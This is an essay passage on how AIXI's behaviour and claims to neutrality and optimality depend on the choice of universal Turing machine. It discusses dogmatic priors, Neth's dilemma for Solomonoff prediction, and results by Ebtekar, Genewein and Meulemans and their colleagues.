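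The main theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues limits how far any rival's log loss can fall below that of the resulting predictor. Apart from a constant that depends on the shared machine, the gap can be no larger than the amount of information about the data that the rival's program contains and the oracle lacks. A further theorem shows that no short program can reliably create such information. A rival with future data built in would do better, but nobody has a way to write one before the data arrive. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the exact choice of the shared machine matters little, as long as certain machines used in their proofs have short interpreters on it.

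For prediction this is a good answer, but a dogmatic machine would also satisfy the condition. It runs every program of the ordinary machine with three extra bits, so each of those interpreters would be at most three bits longer. Storing an ordinary machine on the oracle tape wouldn't help either, because every program that uses it would still come in eight versions, seven of which would punish the agent for departing from the policy. If the shared machine were ordinary and a dogmatic one were stored at a ten-bit address, the dogma would receive only about a thousandth of the weight. The choice of which machine is shared and which is stored therefore matters for an agent that acts.

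Ebtekar and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only log loss, which allows a predictor to hedge, and that many real settings require a commitment to one action. The guarantee fails even if the action is just to guess the next bit. If every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, the predictor is always wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that some bound for other kinds of loss may exist, and leave it to future work. Such a bound would still apply only to data that the predictor can't influence.

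People who had to agree on a machine would look at it first and reject one that punished agents for pressing the wrong button. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest choosing a machine that is easy to build from physical processes, much as Hibbard wanted one that favors environments resembling the physical world. These criteria are sensible, but they come from what people already believe about the world. Even after everyone agrees on a machine, different observers have different information on their tapes. A machine with a finite amount of information loaded onto its tape is equivalent to another universal machine with an empty tape, so the engineer who fills the tape is still choosing a prior.

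### How do ordinary machines behave?

Leike and Hutter designed all their bad machines to make AIXI perform badly. The results about natural machines don't establish whether AIXI would do well on a machine that wasn't designed this way, such as one that runs binary lambda calculus. Orseau's theorem covers ordinary machines too, but it doesn't show how much reward AIXI would lose in the kinds of environment that people care about.

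Legg and Veness's tests with BF come closest to direct evidence, but they used BF to generate the environments, and the winning agent, MC-AIXI, had its own prior over a much smaller class of models. The tests therefore show how an ordinary machine works as a measure of intelligence, but provide little evidence of how it would work as AIXI's prior.

There is an informal reason to expect less trouble from an ordinary machine. A punished twin usually has far less weight than the plain environment, because its program is longer. Replacing the 0 in the twin's program with a 1 gives a program of about the same length that rewards departures forever, which pushes AIXI's estimate in the opposite direction. In the bandit whose arms give rewards of 0.3 and 0.9, this threat of punishment would hardly affect AIXI's choice.

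That argument covers three programs, while AIXI averages over infinitely many, and no program can compute the exact average. AIXI's first few actions also depend heavily on the shortest programs, and the order of these programs by length can differ even between equally small languages.

There is also no sound way yet to claim that bad machines are rare, because that claim needs a probability distribution over universal machines. Müller looked for such a distribution and proved that his random walk could not supply one. Weighting machines by the length of their descriptions would give a distribution, but it would depend on the machine used to measure those lengths.

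## Does the dependence undermine AIXI as a general or neutral model of intelligence?

As long as nobody can single out a natural machine, "AIXI" is the name of a family of agents, one for each universal machine. How much this matters depends on what one claims for AIXI. Four claims often run together:

- AIXI is general, because it treats every computable environment as possible.
- AIXI is neutral, because it favors no environment without a reason.
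- AIXI is optimal, because no other agent does better.
- AIXI is useful as an ideal, because theorists can reason about it and compare real agents with it.

AIXI remains general, at least in this narrow sense, when the machine changes. But the claim that it is neutral fails unless someone can justify the choice of machine, and AIXI is optimal only relative to a prior. Whether it is still useful as an ideal depends on its purpose.

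### Two senses of "general"

Every universal prior gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, so no change of machine makes AIXI rule one out. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, makes a strong case for the value of this breadth. The report, whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, uses AIXI as the theoretical endpoint. It points out that AIXI, unlike standard machine learning frameworks, doesn't have to assume that the rules of the environment stay the same. AIXI's class even includes worlds with people in them, assuming the widely accepted conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources.

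The class of worlds that AIXI considers leaves out the same ones on every universal machine. No program can compute AIXI, so a world that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class. Meulemans and colleagues remove this limitation with a wider class, in which worlds can contain other agents of the same kind.

In ordinary speech, though, a general agent is one that can do many different things. On a dogmatic machine, AIXI may never pull the better arm of a bandit, even though it always regards the true bandit as possible. Genewein and colleagues need this practical kind of generality because they define superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually every task. To do that, an agent has to give environments suitable weights as well as consider all of them.

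### How much of the prior follows from first principles?

Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI's preference for simple environments is "not an arbitrary choice", because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. A short argument supports part of this. The weights of a prior add up to at most 1, so at most a million programs can have a weight of one in a million or more, and every program longer than all of these has less. The same holds for any smaller weight, so a prior over infinitely many programs must eventually favor shorter ones, whichever machine is used.

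But the argument supports only the general shape of the prior, and the choice of machine determines how programs are ranked within it. One can give the highest weight to a program with a billion bits, or swap the weights of any two programs, and the weights still shrink in the long run. Even a dogmatic prior meets that requirement.

In a passage on the theory's shortcomings, Genewein and colleagues say that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but that in practice it may be more than a theoretical nuisance. Meulemans and colleagues say more directly that by adopting Solomonoff's prior, they removed an arbitrary choice of beliefs but "introduced an arbitrary choice" of universal machine. They add that the encoding, the rule that turns descriptions of machines into strings of bits, is also arbitrary.

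No other agent could be strictly neutral either. Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Equal weights are possible in some finite classes, but Hibbard showed that they can make learning useless there. The most anyone can ask is that AIXI favor no environment without a reason, which means that the choice of universal machine must be justified.

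Defenders of AIXI can argue that the choice of machine makes only a finite difference, and for a predictor and two ordinary programming languages, that difference is negligible. If an interpreter between the languages takes 100,000 bits, and a camera records a million bits per second, the camera supplies 10 billion bits in under three hours, so the extra log loss averages at most 0.00001 bits per recorded bit. But there is no such estimate for arbitrary machines, so the argument requires a judgment about which machines are ordinary. For an agent that acts, even a difference of three bits can be too large to ignore.

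The missing reason could also be that simplicity is an objective feature of the world, which any sufficiently intelligent being would recognize and which ordinary programming languages roughly capture. But nobody has defined simplicity in this sense, and ordinary languages may give similar measures of simplicity only because people with similar brains designed them for similar purposes.

### From "universally optimal" to optimal under a prior

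An agent with different starting weights may do better than AIXI in the actual world, even though AIXI rules out no computable environment, uses all its evidence, and plans with unlimited computing power. Those strengths made it natural for Hutter to expect that AIXI would be universally optimal.

Genewein and colleagues now make the narrower claim that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This is true for every choice of universal machine because it restates AIXI's definition, so it is true even of an AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it pull the worse arm of a bandit forever.

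The report also makes stronger claims that do depend on the machine. One is that AIXI, provided it has seen all the training data, is certain to overtake more specialized algorithms eventually as a set of benchmarks broadens and approaches the Legg-Hutter measure. This assumes that the benchmarks' weights approach those of AIXI's own machine. With weights from another machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and the training data would correct this only if they included evidence about the actions that AIXI wrongly avoids. The report also claims that Solomonoff induction makes the fewest errors on average. That claim depends less on the machine, because changing the machine adds only a limited number of bits to a predictor's total loss.

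Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI solves the exploration problem automatically, because actions that reduce its uncertainty help it earn more reward later and so already have a high expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same mechanism but say it is often not enough to overcome dogmatic beliefs.

Both descriptions are accurate, because AIXI uses its prior to calculate the value of information. On the three-bit dogmatic machine, it assigns probability 7/8 to the possibility that a forbidden action would only reveal that it is in hell, where the knowledge is useless. AIXI explores exactly as much as is worthwhile under its prior, and Orseau's theorem shows that this isn't enough for asymptotic optimality, whichever machine is chosen.

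### The machine as a store of knowledge

A designer can look for a well-informed universal machine rather than one without assumptions. An agent that starts with no knowledge wastes time on possibilities that its designer could have told it to disregard. On this view, the dependence is an advantage because it lets the designer build in existing knowledge, and choosing the machine is part of designing the agent.

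Leike and Hutter cite a 2014 paper by Sunehag and Hutter, *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World*, for the conclusion that AIXI is relative to the choice of universal Turing machine. They say the paper also anticipated that a bad choice could have drastic consequences.

Genewein and colleagues come close to the same view when they discuss the criticism of AIXI that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong standard for systems that have to work in ours. Strictly limiting the class to tasks of present and future human interest would be a strong assumption and would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They suggest a different universal machine as a softer option, since it shifts weight towards the relevant worlds without excluding the others.

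By the mixing lemma, a designer can give seven eighths of the weight to a mixture of the relevant worlds for a penalty of three bits. If the designer was wrong about which worlds are relevant, a predictor's total log loss rises by at most those three bits. But a dogma can be installed for no greater penalty. For an agent that acts, the lemma can therefore be used to build in superstition as easily as knowledge, and requiring universality does not distinguish between the two.

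AIXI's weights on environments can come from the choice of machine or from experience, and experience on one machine can have the same effect as a change of machine. Suppose that AIXI runs on an ordinary machine and has already had some experience. Its updated weights still leave every future possible, because for each environment there is another that first reproduces the past experience and then behaves like the original. Apart from a constant factor that affects no decision, the updated mixture is itself a universal mixture, so a different machine could have supplied it from the start.

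This suggests a test by which a machine contains knowledge if its weights resemble those that an ordinary machine would reach from the designer's actual evidence. For example, a designer who has measured the payoffs of a bandit's arms may build them into the machine. The dogmatic machine fails the test because nobody has observed the punishments it predicts. But the test again starts from an ordinary machine, so it helps only people who already agree on one.

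Genewein and colleagues suggest a possible remedy for a poorly chosen machine: collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a model on it to approximate a universal predictor or agent. This is sensible for prediction, and it supplies knowledge through data instead of requiring someone to write down a machine by hand. An agent needs more, because recordings of what others did may not show what would happen if the agent itself acted differently. Genewein and colleagues note, in a different context, that observing others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions.

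### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the standard defenses of Solomonoff's theory undermine each other. His argument concerns prediction and runs as follows:

1. Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine, which makes it look subjective.
2. Defenders reply that the choice doesn't matter in the long run. No Solomonoff prior gives probability zero to anything that another considers possible, so any two of them almost surely converge as data accumulate.
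3. No program can compute any of these priors, so nobody can use one.
4. Defenders reply that people and machines can use approximations.
5. A usable approximation has to be computable. It should also obey the laws of probability, since an agent that breaks them may accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money.
6. Every computable approximation of this kind gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
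7. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they converge.

A defender can therefore appeal to convergence only by accepting that the theory is unusable. If they rely on the approximations instead, the subjectivity of those approximations may never disappear.

Hilary Putnam proved the sixth step in 1963, using the sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor never assigns the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence shrinks to zero. Unlike the corresponding sequence for Solomonoff's predictor, this one is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each prediction.

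As a crude example of the last step, suppose one predictor treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, so it gives probability zero to an endless run of 0s. Another gives probability 1/2 to the endless run and 1/2 to fair coin tosses. If the first ten bits are all 0, the second predictor raises its probability for the endless run to 1024/1025, or about 99.9 per cent, while the first keeps it at zero, so they disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Neth cites a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart for the general case: if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence.

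The approximations can differ because they start from different machines or because they use different methods on the same machine. So even a convincing argument for one natural machine would leave open the choice of method, which might matter forever.

Neth considers the objection that someone could adopt a Solomonoff prior and use computable approximations only as tools to estimate what it implies, as one uses a calculator for the digits of π. He accepts that this would escape the dilemma if it were possible, but doubts that a physical agent can have a prior that no program can compute, since all of the agent's behavior comes from computable processes.

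Another answer is to accept an explicit limit on the approximation's generality. A predictor can give positive probability to every sequence that some program produces within a fixed time limit for each bit. Any two such predictors converge on all those sequences. Putnam's construction still yields a sequence that each predictor fails to predict, but that sequence takes longer to compute than the limit allows. Neth anticipates this kind of agreement and objects that it assumes more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid. Neth is right, but assuming a limit on how much computation the world performs is much weaker than assuming what will happen next.

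AIXI has less of a choice in this dilemma than a predictor does. Accepting uncomputability allows a predictor to keep convergence, but this doesn't work for an agent that acts. Two AIXIs with different universal machines and unlimited computing power can keep choosing different arms of the same bandit forever.

### Does performance depend on the interpreter?

A more radical objection is that calling a piece of software the most intelligent possible has no definite meaning, because the software's behavior depends on what runs it. The same string of bits may play chess on one machine and print nonsense on another.

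The objection applies to rankings that average over all environments, but not to a given policy's results in a specified environment. The choice of machine affects which policy counts as AIXI and how much each environment counts in the overall score. It doesn't affect the value of a fixed policy in a particular environment. For example, an agent that always pulls an arm that pays 0.3 earns 0.3 per pull, whatever language describes the agent.

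A possible remedy is to describe the agent and the world together, rather than treating the agent as software outside the world. Meulemans and colleagues do this with agents that have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy as well as its environment. But the prior over universes still requires a universal machine to measure the lengths of their programs.

Embedded agents can also have dogmatic beliefs, and these may be harder to correct. AIXI on a dogmatic machine believes that a forbidden action would cause a punishment. An embedded agent may instead take its own departure from a policy as evidence that it has always been in a low-reward universe. Meulemans and colleagues show that, for any deterministic policy and any environment, some dogmatic beliefs make exactly that policy the agent's best response.

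### What can still serve as an ideal?

In 1997, Solomonoff defended his uncomputable theory of prediction as a kind of "gold standard" (quoted in Neth). In the paper where they show how badly AIXI can behave, Leike and Hutter say that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI, although it is a relative theory. Meulemans and colleagues hope that their embedded agents will set such a standard for settings where several agents learn about one another.

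Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately tell an engineer how to build a modern engine. The comparison shows how an ideal can be useful without being a design. But the theoretical limit on an engine's efficiency depends only on the two temperatures it works between, while AIXI's maximum score and the behavior that achieves it depend on which universal Turing machine somebody chooses.

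Some results do hold on every machine, and two theorems by Meulemans and colleagues show how these differ from results that don't. The first concerns an agent whose policy may have much in common with that of another agent in its environment. Suppose that both run the same program, which is a million bits long and can't be shortened. Describing the two separately takes about two million bits. Describing a universe that contains both takes only a little more than one million, because the description can use the program twice. The prior therefore gives that universe far more weight than it would if the two policies were unrelated, and the agent expects similar agents to behave similarly.

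Meulemans and colleagues prove that every universal machine has pairs of policy and environment with arbitrarily strong connections of this kind. Roughly, the strength of a connection is the number of bits saved by describing the two together. If the interpreters between two machines are 10,000 bits long in each direction, switching machines changes each of the three description lengths by at most 10,000 bits. The saving therefore changes by at most 30,000 bits, which is small compared with a million. If the interpreters are longer, one can choose a longer shared program. A fixed change in bits can't eliminate a saving that can be made arbitrarily large, but it may substantially change a value confined between 0 and 1.

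The other theorem concerns agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behavior after that, such as Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead. Self-AIXI needs a certain condition to hold in order to learn to act as well as AIXI, and its inventors had conjectured that this condition holds for all reasonable classes of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this. For any fixed planning depth, they construct a universal machine and a computable environment in which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs. This can happen if, for example, the agent wrongly predicts that it would act foolishly after an unfamiliar action, and so never takes that action.

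This failure is worse than AIXI's. Even on a bad machine, AIXI does what is best according to its prior, but these agents may not. The choice of machine therefore affects both the ideal and how closely a simpler agent can approach it. Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless keep the framework and treat safe exploration, which could correct dogmatic beliefs, as an open problem.

AIXI is therefore a sound ideal for studying what follows from beliefs of this general form, as long as the theorems hold for every choice of universal Turing machine, but it gives little reason to expect that a similar agent will do well.

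### Where defenders and critics part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether "contrived" can be defined for machines without referring to another machine. Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind their bad priors should count as unnatural, and few people would object, but a limit on interpreter length can't express this without a reference machine. The question would be settled in the defenders' favor by a definition that mentioned no preferred machine, admitted several ordinary languages and excluded even the one-bit dogmatic machine, or in the critics' favor by a proof that no such definition exists. Müller's theorem rules out one candidate, and his relabelling argument suggests that others will fail too.

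Defining a good machine as one on which AIXI doesn't get stuck in simple tasks would make AIXI's success at those tasks true by definition rather than a discovery about AIXI.

A more promising approach is to look at how someone chose the machine. A machine might count as contrived if its designer built it with a particular policy or environment in mind. Binary lambda calculus passes this test because nobody designed it that way. The test needs no reference machine, and it resembles the rule that scientists should state a hypothesis before looking at the data. However, it depends on the designer's intentions, which can't appear in AIXI's mathematical definition, and a machine that passes may still work badly.

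People also disagree about whether an ideal of intelligence has to be free of prior assumptions. Subjective Bayesians, who treat a prior as a personal belief, say it doesn't. Leonard Savage, a founder of this school, thought that honest people who reason correctly and communicate freely could still disagree. Neth accepts that his dilemma raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians and affects only those who want a universal or objective prior. For a subjective Bayesian, AIXI describes how to act well on given beliefs, and no choice of machine is the one correct choice because no set of beliefs is.

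Anyone who wants AIXI to mark a single endpoint of intelligence can't give this answer. Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum, ordered by the Legg-Hutter measure. They don't use the measure literally, so they can tolerate some vagueness, but they need the order to stay roughly the same across machines. Researchers could test this by generating environments in several unrelated programming languages and ranking the same agents on each set. Legg and Veness have done this with variants of one language. If the rankings agreed, the choice among those languages would matter little for this purpose, but if they often reversed, anyone using the continuum would have to name a machine.

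A mathematical result undermines the more ambitious idea that AIXI defines the best way to act for an agent that assumes nothing about its world. For an agent with a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal on some universal machine. The definition therefore rules out none of these policies until someone chooses a machine.
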